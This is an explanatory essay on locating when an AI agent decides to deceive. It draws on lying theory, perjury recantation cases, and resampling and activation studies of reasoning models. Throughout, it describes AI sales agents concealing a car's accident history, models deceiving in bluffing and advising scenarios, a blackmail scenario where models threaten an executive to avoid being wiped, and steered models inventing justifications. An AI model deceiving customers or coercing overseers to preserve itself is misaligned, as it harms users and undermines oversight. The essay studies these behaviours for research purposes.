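Q could also have noticed its mistake and kept quiet. *The intent to deceive* (Chisholm and Feehan, 1977) distinguishes causing someone to have a false belief from letting a false belief continue. Many philosophers treat lying more narrowly than deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* sets out the view that a lie requires a statement, so nobody can lie by saying nothing unless both sides have agreed to treat silence as a signal. If a dealer's website promised that its assistant always mentions accidents in its first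 message, leaving one out could be a lie.

The formal definition of deception covers silence, because saying nothing is one of the values that a decision can take. Suppose Q earns 10 if the car sells. After rereading the record, it can correct itself and lose the sale, or stay silent and make it. If the sale were guaranteed, correcting itself would also earn Q 10, so Q intends to sell the car by staying silent. The customer's belief is false and Q no longer shares it, so Q's silence deceives her, even though its original answer was an honest mistake. A modeller who includes only the first answer would miss this deception. By contrast, the federal false-statement statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, punishes concealment only where the person had a legal duty to disclose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2018).

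Philosophers disagree about what a retraction takes back. Some hold that withdrawing a statement cancels it, so that the lie no longer stands. Others hold that a retraction ends only the speaker's commitments, such as the obligation to defend the statement if challenged, and that the speaker has still lied. The answer depends partly on what making a statement involves. According to James Edwin Mahon, some philosophers hold that to assert something is to assure the listener that it is true and to invite her trust. P's correction withdraws that assurance, but the customer has already relied on it in deciding to stay.

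The verdicts on P fit the second position. P's correction affects only later decisions. It doesn't change what the customer believed when she decided to stay, or why P wanted her to believe it.

### When perjury is complete

Courts have faced the same question with witnesses who lie under oath and then correct themselves. The general perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1621, applies to anyone who, under oath, willfully states something material that they do not believe to be true. The leading case on corrections is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Norris* (1937). In September 1930 a man who had tried to run for the U.S. Senate told a Senate subcommittee that he had received no money for his campaign. The next day, after hearing another witness, Johnson, testify, he consulted his lawyer, asked to return to the stand, and admitted that Johnson had given him $50 and a $500 bond. At his trial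 he conceded that he had known his first answers were false.

His lawyers argued that a court should consider a witness's testimony as a whole, and that there is no perjury if the testimony is true in the end. This treats the whole episode as the unit. An appeals court agreed that a full correction during the hearing would clear him, but the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction. It held that the crime is complete once the witness makes a deliberately false statement. If a later retraction could undo the crime, a witness could lie, wait to see whether anyone found out, and tell the truth only if someone did.

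The Court added that correcting an innocent mistake may show that the witness never intended to lie, which would protect Q. The trial judge had told the jury that it could consider the retraction in deciding whether the first answers were intentionally false. The Congressional Research Service notes that a correction soon after the statement can prevent a perjury conviction for this reason. But P corrects itself as quickly as Q, because P planned to. A prompt correction is therefore weak evidence of innocence when the speaker could have benefited from the false statement before correcting it.

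In 1970 Congress passed a second perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1623, for testimony in federal courts and before grand juries. Section 1623(d) bars prosecution under that statute for some witnesses who admit that they lied. They must admit the lie in the same continuous proceeding in which they told it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes* adds that the admission must be unambiguous, so asking to clarify or supplement earlier testimony is not enough. The statute also requires that, at the time of the admission, the lie has not substantially affected the proceeding, "or" it has not become clear that the lie has been or will be exposed.

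Courts disagree about that "or". Most have read it as "and", so a witness must meet both conditions. The fullest argument for this reading is in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Moore* (1979). Moore, a police officer, told a grand jury that he had never asked a colleague about an investigation into a carryout restaurant. He offered to correct his testimony after prosecutors played him a recording of the conversation. The court observed that Congress had modelled the provision on a New York rule that required both conditions, and that nobody in Congress had suggested changing this. If either condition were enough, a witness caught lying could escape prosecution by correcting the testimony, as long as the lie had not yet done much harm.

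In *United States v. Smith* (1994), the Eighth Circuit read the statute's "or" literally and held that meeting either condition was enough to bar prosecution. Smith had told a grand jury that a $2,400 deposit in her account did not come from her boyfriend, then admitted that it did after looking through her bank records during a 38-minute break. The court reasoned that the text was plain and that courts should resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. It accepted that requiring both conditions might give witnesses a stronger reason to tell the truth from the start, but left that choice to Congress.

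Whether a witness must meet one condition or both can change the outcome of a case. In *United States v. Fornaro* (1990), the government conceded that the lie had not substantially affected a bail hearing, but the Second Circuit still required the witness to show that the lie's exposure had not become manifest. In *United States v. Scrimgeour* (1981), a trial judge had read "or" literally and dismissed the charge, but the Fifth Circuit followed *Moore* and required both conditions. In *United States v. Lewis* (1994), the District of Massachusetts cited the decision in Smith's case but noted that courts in its circuit must require both.

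The D.C. Circuit also distinguished recantation from defences such as insanity, which make a defendant less guilty or not guilty at all. A successful recantation bars prosecution of a witness who is still guilty, in order to encourage others to correct their testimony. On this account, the law removes some of the consequences of the lie but still treats the statement as a lie, much as the second philosophical position does.

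### Whether the listener acted, and what prompted the correction

These statutes concern sworn testimony, so they apply to a sales agent only by analogy, but the two conditions in section 1623(d) separate features that the formal definition treats very differently. Suppose that a customer's decision to stay counts as a substantial effect on the proceeding, and that a customer who pastes a vehicle history report into the chat makes it clear that the agent's false statement has been or will be exposed.

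| When the agent corrects a deliberate lie | Courts that require both conditions | Eighth Circuit | Formal definition, for an agent with P's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she has acted on it, unprompted | No prosecution | No prosecution | No deception |
| Before she has acted on it, after she pastes the report | Prosecution | No prosecution | No deception |
| After she has stayed because of it, unprompted | Prosecution | No prosecution | Deception |
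| After she has stayed because of it, after she pastes the report | Prosecution | Prosecution | Deception |

P is in the third row, so the courts would disagree about it. Under the formal definition, the verdict depends only on whether the customer made a decision in between, not on whether she pasted the report.

This gives modellers a way to set the time scale. If a denial and its correction are in the same message, and the customer reads the whole message before doing anything, none of her decisions depend on the false sentence. The agent therefore hasn't deceived her, even if it made a separate decision for each token. If the two are in different messages, she could act between them, and staying in the chat counts as acting. The law is stricter, because a lie can be material if it was capable of influencing the person who heard it, even if she never believed it. If it was material, the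 witness has committed perjury under section 1621, whereas deception under the formal definition requires the lie to have had an effect. Anyone who scores recorded conversations has to choose between these standards when an agent corrects itself.

Planning matters less to the formal verdict than we might expect. Suppose agent R earns 10 for a sale and nothing for a customer who stays without buying. R always denies the accident, but in 20% of conversations the customer then says something that leads R to admit the truth, and she leaves without buying. R's policy is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, while admitting the accident at the start is worth 0. If the purchases in the other 80% of conversations were guaranteed, admitting the accident at the start would also be worth 8, so R intended those purchases. But R did not intend the remaining 20% of customers to stay, because they never buy and guaranteeing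 that they stay would add nothing to its payoff.

Under the definition, R therefore did not deceive the customers to whom it later told the truth, even though it told them the same lie for the same reason. P counts as a deceiver even though it planned its correction from the start, while R does not, even though it would have sold the car on a lie if the customer had said nothing. The definition covers only deceptions that work as intended, so it excludes attempts that the agent abandons. Perjury law avoids this result because it applies to the statement at the time the witness makes it.

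The calculation for R also doesn't specify what the 20% of customers said. They may have mentioned that their children would be riding in the car, or they may have produced a history report. R's payoff is the same either way, so the definition treats a change of heart and an admission under pressure alike. The courts that require both conditions treat them differently, and R's case illustrates why. If a correction after exposure carries no penalty, R loses nothing by lying and waiting to be caught. Honesty would be R's best policy only if the penalty for each admitted lie exceeded 40, because 0.2 × 40 cancels the expected gain of 8.

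In Smith's case, the trial court reasoned that the falsity was manifest because the government already had her bank records. The Eighth Circuit sent the case back because the test is whether exposure was objectively manifest to the witness. For a language model, the exposure therefore has to be among its observations when it writes the correction. A report in the chat counts, but a check that the dealer runs without telling the model does not.

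Corrections to investigators get less protection. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1001 offers no safe harbour to someone who corrects a false statement. The Ninth Circuit (2015) heard the case of a woman who told investigators she hadn't shared her work email login, then phoned them later that day to correct this. It rejected her argument that the call undid the false statement, citing an earlier case in which a man corrected himself only after a customs inspector had become suspicious. It also noted that it had never settled whether section 1001 allows a recantation defence.

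The U.S. Department of Justice advises that prosecutors should not normally bring a perjury charge after a recantation they solicited, even if the witness doesn't qualify under section 1623(d). The advice makes sense as a way to obtain the truth, but a solicited correction shows less about the speaker than an unprompted one. If the customer asks "Are you sure?" and the sales agent then admits the accident, the transcript doesn't show whether the agent would otherwise have corrected itself in the next message or let her buy the car.

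## Resampling experiments: where in the text a deceptive outcome is settled

A transcript records one run of a model. Anyone with access to the model can also rerun it many times from any point in the text to see what else it might have written. Researchers call this resampling. Doing this at each point in the text gives an estimate of how likely an outcome is from there, so it can locate the sentence after which a lie became likely.

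### Reading a commitment point from a series

Suppose the sales agent reasons privately before it answers the customer, and in one run it denies the accident. We keep the first sentence of its reasoning, generate 50 continuations, and count how many end in a denial. Then we do the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Last sentence kept | Share of continuations that deny the accident |
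|---|---|
| "The customer is asking about accidents." | 0.10 |
| "The records show a collision last year." | 0.12 |
| "She'll leave if I mention it, so I'll say the car is clean." | 0.81 |
| "I'll keep the reply short and friendly." | 0.95 |

The third sentence is the commitment point because it raises the denial rate by 0.69, and most continuations after it end in a denial. The fourth sentence adds only 0.14. Even after the fourth, one continuation in twenty admits the accident.

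The jump is a causal effect, since the kept text and the fixed weights settle the probabilities of everything that follows.

The rates in a series also constrain each other. The rate after the second sentence is the average of the rates that would follow each possible third sentence, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. If that average is 0.12, the model had at most a 15% chance of writing a third sentence that takes the rate to 0.81 or higher, since 0.12 / 0.81 = 0.148. So a large jump from a low rate always comes from a sentence that the model would usually not have written. An agent that denies every accident, whatever it writes on the way, has a rate of 1.00 throughout. Its text has no jump and so no commitment point, although the agent may be more determined to lie than one whose rate does jump.

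### From single tokens to sentences

The method was first applied to individual tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, an older model, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They generated one response to each question, then went through it token by token. At each token, they tried up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. They then used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers.

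In one response, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the model named Mia Sara, after which almost every continuation gave the wrong answer. In a maths problem, the answer changed at an opening parenthesis that introduced unnecessary information. The share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for a simple coin-flipping puzzle to 63% for joining the last letters of four names. It was 43% for a general knowledge test and 7% for short stories.

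Bigelow and colleagues suggested that language models may decide what to say as they write. A person who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" will not change the story to fit, but a language model might. They acknowledged that a model with hidden reasoning could be different. Activation experiments have since complicated their view, because researchers can read some decisions from a network before it writes anything. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) applies Bigelow and colleagues' idea to three maths problems with a small Llama model. The model left out part of each problem when it chose a common token, such as a comma after "There are 4 friends", over a more specific word such as "invited". Weakening its preference for common tokens led it to the right answers, though the paper calls these examples illustrative.

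Resampling at every token takes a lot of computation. Analysing a single response took about a million tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled at each sentence instead, partly because sentences are more coherent than tokens and often match steps of reasoning, while a paragraph may mix several steps. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect response and generated 100 continuations from each sentence.

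Their measure of a sentence's importance compares the final answers that follow it with those that follow a replacement. A new sentence may just repeat the old one in other words, so they count only replacements with a clearly different meaning. The importance is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid \text{replacement})\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid \text{original})\,\big],$$

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For the made-up series, if replacements for the third sentence left the denial rate at 0.12, its importance would be about 1.1.

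By this measure, the most important sentences set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. Calculations mattered less, although most earlier work would have ranked them highest. Earlier researchers usually interrupted the model at each sentence and forced it to answer at once. A calculation changes that forced answer a good deal, even though the model may have been bound to make the calculation once it chose its plan.

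In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It starts with five digits of four bits each, which gives 20, but the first digit needs only three bits, so the answer is 19. The model's chance of reaching the right answer falls from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rises sharply at the thirteenth, where it says it will convert the number to decimal. Forcing an answer at that point does not reveal the rise, because the model has not yet worked anything out.

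The maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues used forced choices, which show what the agent would have done if stopped at each point. Resampling shows where the agent would have ended up if left to continue. The two can differ whenever an agent is likely to change its choice later, so the halfway point at which the maze moves settled may not be a commitment point in the resampling sense.

### When reasoning turns deceptive

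Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, applied sentence-level resampling to deception on a much larger scale. They built five scenarios in which the model can gain from a false or misleading act, but did not tell it to deceive. A program labels each act by comparing it with facts that only one side can see.

| Scenario | The model's role | What the program labels deceptive |
|---|---|---|
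| Bluff | Plays cards face down and claims their rank | A card that doesn't match the claim |
| Maze guide | Directs an explorer and earns more the longer the trip takes | Any direction that isn't on a shortest path |
| Investment adviser | Recommends a product and earns commission | Recommending the product with the highest commission, the lowest return and the highest risk |
| Car sales | Answers a buyer's questions about a used car with known defects | Choosing to conceal the defect rather than disclose it |
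| Offer negotiation | Replies to a job offer | Claiming a higher offer from elsewhere |

The researchers ran four open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b and three small models trained to reason in the style of DeepSeek's R1. For each scenario they ran a model repeatedly from the same starting state, and when it behaved honestly in one run and deceptively in another, they kept one of each. This gave 100,000 pieces of reasoning, half of them deceptive. They generated 50 continuations from each sentence they examined. The full dataset covers about 1.46 million sentences and over 94.1 million continuations.

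The rate of deceptive continuations usually stays flat for long stretches, so Merrill and Srivastava did not examine every sentence. For each piece of reasoning, they searched for the first point at which more than half the continuations were deceptive, then repeatedly examined the middle of whichever interval showed the largest rise. They examined 14 or 15 sentences per piece, out of an average of 43 to 70.

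They call a sentence a deceptive "commitment juncture" if it raises the deception rate by more than 0.3, and an honest one if it lowers the rate by more than 0.3. With 50 continuations, the standard error is at most 0.071 for a single rate and about 0.10 for the difference between two rates, so the threshold is about three standard errors. When they found a jump of at least 0.3 using 100 continuations, the estimates from 50 continuations showed it within one sentence of the same position 94.4% of the time.

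| Model | Deceptive runs with a jump towards deception | Honest runs with a jump towards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.0% | 71.0% |

The jumps towards deception came on average between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning. But in three of the four models, most deceptive runs had no such jump. A rate that goes 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 never rises by more than 0.3 in one step, yet the model ends up almost certain to deceive. A rate that starts high can't make a large jump upwards either. From 0.75 it can rise by at most 0.25, but it can easily fall by 0.3. This could be why gpt-oss-20b shows few jumps towards deception and many towards honesty. In the car sales scenario, 14.5% of its deceptive runs had a jump, while 80.1% of its honest runs did, on average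 only a third of the way through. That pattern would fit a model that tends towards concealment from the start and sometimes turns to honesty as it reasons.

These figures also depend on which situations Merrill and Srivastava kept. They included only those in which the model lied in some runs and not in others, so a situation in which it always lied would be missing. Their data can show where the outcome is settled when both outcomes were possible, but not how often it is settled from the start.

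Paid online workers checked the junctures in two tests, each with 100 examples and five workers per example. In the first test, workers read the reasoning up to the juncture, either with or without the juncture itself, and guessed what the model would do. All the examples ended in deception, and a majority of workers predicted it in 26.1% of examples without the juncture and 78.7% with it. In the second test, workers read the whole reasoning and marked the earliest sentence where the decision became clear. About a third of the time, they answered that no sentence made it clear. When a majority did choose a sentence, it matched the computed one 96.8% of the time. Individual workers agreed less often, between 63% and 88% of the time depending on the model. So when there is a sharp jump, a reader can usually see it in the text.

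### Predicting and suppressing the jump

Merrill and Srivastava then tried to predict junctures from the text so far. They trained classifiers on four scenarios and tested them on the fifth. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen juncture above a randomly chosen ordinary sentence, so guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers that used only the words scored at most 0.544. The words that signal a commitment differ between scenarios, for example "commission" in one and "conceal" in another.

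Classifiers that used the network's activations did better, scoring 0.645 to 0.714. Those that used attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs earlier tokens as it processes the current one, scored 0.641 to 0.729, and those that combined both scored 0.701 to 0.755. The most useful sign was a change in how much attention went to the current sentence compared with earlier text. So something about settling on a deceptive act carries over from card games to job offers. But a classifier with a score of 0.75 would still rank an ordinary sentence above a real juncture a quarter of the time, and ordinary sentences are far more common.

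A network divides its attention among many components called heads. Merrill and Srivastava used the card game to find a small set of heads, less than a tenth of the total in every model, that contributed most to the deceptive sentence. When they replaced the activity of these heads with activity from an honest continuation of the same text, the deceptive sentence became roughly a third to three quarters less likely, depending on the model. The effect carried over to the other scenarios. Changing randomly chosen heads had a much smaller effect. The evidence is weakest for gpt-oss-20b, because copying activity from unrelated deceptive sentences had almost as large an effect there.

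That experiment measures how likely the model is to write one particular sentence, but a model that doesn't write it may still deceive a few sentences later. In a separate test on one model, they nudged the same heads in an honest direction for the first 50 tokens after the kept text, then let the model finish. The deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%.

They say their labels track actions, not intentions, so a maze guide that misjudges the route counts as deceptive, as does an adviser that misreads a table. The labels also don't depend on whether the other side believed the claim or acted on it, so they cover only part of the formal definition of deception. In several scenarios, the model must choose from a few named actions, such as disclosing an issue or concealing it. I suspect this makes commitment look sharper than it would in an ordinary conversation, where the agent can mislead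 someone without choosing an option called "conceal".

### Stated motives in a blackmail scenario

When a model gives a reason for what it does, resampling can test whether the sentence stating the reason affected the action. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario developed by Anthropic researchers. The model plays an assistant that reads a company's email. It learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him.

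They took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A model may drop a sentence and then make the same point later, so they also counted how many rounds of resampling it took before an idea stopped coming back. They measured the idea's importance using only continuations in which it never came back.

Sentences about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds, faster than any other kind. Removing them entirely had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003, which would mean an average change of at most about four percentage points if the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. Adding sentences about survival to the reasoning also made almost no difference to how often the models blackmailed.

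Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival work more as justifications after the fact than as causes. They call this a null finding and don't take it as definitive evidence about self-preservation, since their method examines only text and the network's internal representations could differ from what it writes. I would add that they removed the sentences about survival but left the emails about the wipe in place. A model that has just read that it will be wiped at 5 p.m. has little need to write that it would prefer not to be. The experiment therefore tests only whether writing about survival affects the model's decision, and leaves open whether the threat itself does.

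Reading a motive directly from the text is even less reliable. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), researchers told models to write a superficial and an inner line of thought, then asked another model to judge whether the final decision came from a self-preservation instinct. They instructed the judge to count any final decision that serves to keep the model running, even if the model made it for another reason.

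Macar and colleagues also studied influences that a model never mentions. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 where the hint worked. They copied the first part of the hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have affected many small choices, including how often the model stopped to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted runs.

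A model misled by a hint in this way has no obvious commitment point. Macar and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to find a single "lie" in such reasoning. In another test, a model decided whether to interview job applicants. After the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", it said no 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer. A model can therefore state its answer well after the commitment point.

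### Token, sentence or episode

Resampling doesn't settle which of these is the unit of decision, but it limits what each can mean. A single token can redirect an answer, so an outcome is sometimes settled at one token. But that token can be an opening parenthesis, and it would be odd to say that a model decided on its answer by choosing a parenthesis. The token's effect depends on what the model tends to write after it, as in the per-token calculations for the two-word reply.

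Sentences are a convenient unit of measurement. If the rate of deceptive outcomes jumps over the sentence "I'll tell her the car is clean", it may not change until the word "clean", and only token-level resampling could show this. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their estimates depend on how they divide the text. Bogdan and colleagues give reasons for choosing sentences that concern interpretation, and these would apply even if networks never made decisions sentence by sentence.

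When we keep only the prompt and resample the whole reply, the rate of lying is the probability that the model's policy produces a lie in this situation. The rates after later sentences show how one run turned out. If we identify the decision with the policy, a commitment point is just the place where the random draws happened to favour the lie. A model that lies in 10% of runs has the same policy in the runs where it is honest. These studies all resample within a single response. To resample a whole sales conversation, we would also have to generate the customer's replies, and the rates would then depend on how we simulated the customer.

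For the sales agent, I would treat the whole reply as the decision and use sentence-level resampling to find where the lie became likely. If the rate of lying never jumps during a run, the rate when resampling from the prompt shows whether the agent was already likely to lie at the start or gradually became so.

### Testing whether the outcome was the reason

A commitment point shows where the denial was settled but not why. The third sentence of the made-up reasoning mentions the sale, but the agent might have denied the accident anyway, for example because its training examples rarely mention accidents. To test whether the sale was the reason, we need to apply the behavioural definition of intention by guaranteeing the sale, resampling, and checking whether the agent still denies the accident.

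Where we start matters here. Suppose the rates are as follows, again made up.

| Resample from | Denials normally | Denials when the sale is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Just after the third sentence | 0.81 | 0.80 |

When the test starts from the prompt, guaranteeing the sale removes most of the denials, so the agent intended to make the sale. When it starts after the third sentence, the guarantee changes almost nothing, because the text already says that the agent will call the car clean. A researcher who started there would conclude that the agent had no such intention. The test has to start before the commitment point, and choosing where it starts is the same as choosing where to put the decision.

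The guarantee is also hard to supply. Writing it into the model's reasoning by hand works poorly, because Macar and colleagues found that sentences they inserted by hand, or copied from other runs, changed behaviour much less than sentences the model had produced itself at that point. In about a quarter of the blackmail cases, the model carried on as if the inserted sentence weren't there. It is better to change the situation in the prompt, for instance by adding a note that the customer has already signed the contract, though that could still change more than the incentive, as in the GPT-4 translation case. In the blackmail scenario, the equivalent would be an email cancelling the wipe. If the model still blackmailed the executive just as often, survival could not have been its only reason.

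Comparing rates of rare lies would also take more continuations than the 50 that are enough to find a jump. With 50 from each prompt, the difference between rates of 0.10 and 0.02 is only about 1.7 standard errors, but with 500 it is more than five.

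## Activation experiments: decisions and observations inside the network

Resampling shows when a lie became likely, but not which part of the network made it likely. Researchers who have a model's weights can investigate this by reading its activations and changing them while the model runs. If the sales agent's decision to deny the accident is in an activation, they should be able to find it, change it and see the denial disappear.

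### Reading and changing activations

To build a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, save the activation **h** at one layer and token position each time, and label each one with the quantity they want to read. They then fit a simple classifier, often a logistic regression:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}),$$

where **w** is a list of weights and σ turns any number into a probability. They test the probe on examples they left out of the fitting.

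Steering changes an activation. A common method takes the average activation in examples of one kind, subtracts the average in examples of the other kind, and adds the difference **v** while the network runs:

$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}.$$

When the strength α is 1, the average activation of the second kind becomes the average of the first. In a related method called patching, researchers replace an activation with one recorded in another run.

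A probe can read a quantity that the network never uses. Suppose an activation has two components, both equal to 1 when the records list an accident and 0 otherwise, and later layers use only the first. A probe that reads only the second component predicts perfectly whether the records list an accident, yet changing that component has no effect on what the network writes. Steering can also mislead. Adding the steering vector **v** = (1, 1) changes both components and alters the output, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the component the probe found was responsible. A failed attempt to steer is inconclusive too, because later layers may recover the same information from another position in the text.

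### Tool calls that a probe can read before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether reasoning models choose before or after they reason, and studied the choice of whether to call a tool, such as a weather service or a search function. They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Each example in the first, When2Call, has a request and a list of functions, and the right response may be to call a function, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. They built the second from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), combining simple requests that a listed function can handle with requests that no listed function fits.

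They trained probes at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. Before any reasoning, the best layer's probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four pairs of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in all four. Like the scores for commitment junctures, these measure how well the probes rank examples, not how often they predict correctly. The choice the probe read before the reasoning matched the one it read at the end more than 80% of the time, and the reading at the end matched what the model did almost perfectly.

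The probes' scores fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning and later rose to nearly 1. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty as the model checks itself. I suspect the fall also depends partly on which token is probed. The network prepares its whole response at the last token of the prompt, whereas a token early in the reasoning may do little more than help restate the request.

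It is also unclear whether these probes detect a decision. Both benchmarks mix requests that a listed function can handle with requests that none can, so a probe could score well by detecting whether a suitable function exists. In an influence diagram, that fact about the prompt is an observation. It predicts the tool call because a competent model responds to it, so a high score doesn't show whether the probe detects the observation or the decision.

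For their steering experiments, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed **v** from activations just before the reasoning, comparing examples in which the model later called a tool with examples in which it did not. They then steered 100 held-out examples in each direction. The table gives the share of choices that changed at the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on.

| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a tool call | Steered towards a tool call |
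|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The strongest steering setting changed 18% to 29% of choices with reasoning switched off, which was possible only for Qwen3-4B. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size that separates true from false statements in an unrelated logic task. This changed no choices in any model or benchmark, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the network in general.

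However, the control doesn't show whether the direction represents the choice to call a tool or the suitability of the tools. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" and the only available function set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it reasoned that the volume function must be what the user needed and set the volume to 100. It might have reasoned this way because it had already chosen to call a tool or because it misjudged what the function was for.

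The experiment is also weak evidence about timing. The researchers added the vector while the model read the prompt and throughout its reply, so a changed choice shows that the direction matters at some point, possibly during the reasoning. At the usual strongest setting, α was 12, which moves an activation twelve times the distance between the two averages. At the weakest settings, only 3% to 29% of choices changed.

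Esakkiraja and colleagues also had two other language models classify how steering had altered the reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the judges agreed on the category in 58 of the cases where steering induced a tool call. In 53 of these, the reasoning supported the call with invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. Someone reading only the reasoning would have found a reason for each call and no trace of the steering.

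### Runs that start from the same prompt

Before the reasoning starts, a network's activations depend only on the prompt and the weights. Two runs of the same network on the same prompt therefore have identical activations at that point, even if one goes on to deny the accident and the other to admit it.

A probe applied before the reasoning can't distinguish between runs that begin from the same starting state. Merrill and Srivastava kept one deceptive and one honest run from each starting state, so such a probe would score exactly 0.5 over their whole dataset. The scores above 0.90 for tool calls come from comparing different prompts. They show that some prompts lead to a tool call and others don't, and that the network's activations reflect the difference before it writes anything.

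Shkolnikov demonstrated the limit in a guessing game with two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. No run could have stored its own secret choice, because the transcripts, and therefore the activations, were the same up to his question. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models assigned it about 99.9% probability. When he let the sampler pick an option and put the result into the conversation, their later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

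When runs of the same prompt lead to different choices, the difference begins with a sampled token. If a modeller places the sales agent's decision in an activation at the end of the prompt, the agent makes the same decision every time it receives that prompt, whether it lies or not. To find what separates the lying runs from the honest ones, the modeller has to look at activations after their texts diverge.

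### Maze moves that are hard to change from inside

Okcu and colleagues wanted to find out when the moves settle in their maze experiment, and also whether a bad move comes from a wrong belief about the maze, a preference for the wrong cell, or a failure to act on either. They estimated beliefs with probes, which gave a probability for each possible position, for holding the key and for the door being open. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. They estimated preferences with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for cell values that would make the observed moves sensible.

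They then calculated a "belief–action gap", which is how much expected value the agent lost by not making the best single move given its decoded belief. In their constructed example, going right has an expected value of 2.47 and going up has 3.95, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 for moves forced before any reasoning and 0.268 for moves after it. The decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning, and the share of held-out states for which the probe found the exact cell fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Reasoning seems to have made the moves fit the decoded beliefs better without making those beliefs more precise. But the gap depends on a rough estimate of what the agent wanted. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

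The forced choices, made at up to 80 points in the reasoning for each of 1,276 moves, also show how the agent's preference developed. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

The maze moves formed much later than the tool calls seem to have done. A difference between models doesn't explain this, because the maze agent was gpt-oss-20b, and Esakkiraja and colleagues found that probes could also read that model's tool calls before its reasoning. The tasks are a likelier explanation, since a network can recognise from the prompt whether a function fits a request, but it has to work out a route. A modeller who places the decision at the end of the prompt because that worked for tool calls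 would put it in the wrong place for the maze.

Okcu and colleagues next tried to change the agent's preferred move. At 240 points in the reasoning, they inserted the claim that the second most probable move was correct, then made the agent choose immediately. They analysed the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the agent eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Cases in which the choice switched to the inserted move |
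|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. The test shows what the model would do right after reading the claim, not whether it would have kept to the new move. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the blackmail reasoning and let the models continue, the sentences often had little effect.

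Changing activations worked much less well. The researchers chose the activations at the last 12 reasoning tokens before the forced choice because a classifier could predict from them how settled the choice was. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values, against 0.644 for a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning. Steering these activations with a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. Swapping in a small part of the activation from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the whole activation at all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the most effective layer.

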